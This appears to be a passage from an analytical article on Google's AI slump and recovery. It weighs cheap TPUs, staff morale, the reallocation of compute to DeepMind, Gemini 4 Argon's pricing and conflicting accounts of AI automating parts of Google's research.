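Google had cheap chips the whole time, so they cannot explain both its slump and its recovery. Google employees gave the press other reasons for the slump. A DeepMind employee told Axios that Google had neglected AI agents for coding while it defended its search business against ChatGPT (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). Others described burnout and anger over military contracts. Several senior researchers also left.

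Gemini 4 Argon's price is only weak evidence that TPUs make Google's models cheaper. Artificial Analysis found that Gemini cost $1.99 per task on its index, about 60% of the cost with GPT-6 Astra, but Google was offering a 50% launch discount. At full price, a task would cost $3.98, about 20% more than with GPT-6 Astra. Gemini used more than twice as many tokens per task, so Google charged less per token even at full price. That lower price could reflect cheaper chips, a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

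### What Google DeepMind credits

Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This supports the idea that computing power matters, but Google may have moved the extra capacity from other work rather than gained it through cheaper chips. An engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something at Google underperforms, the company usually responds with a reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute". Google replaced DeepMind's leadership in August, though it had probably begun work on Argon before then.

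If Google did move chips to DeepMind, it benefited from controlling a large stock of them, which is a different advantage from making them cheaply. A company that had bought the same number of Nvidia GPUs could have done the same, at greater cost. A lab that rents all its computing power would have had to rent more during a shortage.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt reports that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in a later interview, published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led DeepMind since August, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment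 for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two accounts may describe different periods, since Google released more models after Argon. AI tools could also have sped up some tasks by then without yet speeding up the whole process much. If AI does more of the research, labs will be able to try more ideas and will need more computing power to test them. Google's cheaper TPUs would help, if the company keeps enough of them for DeepMind.
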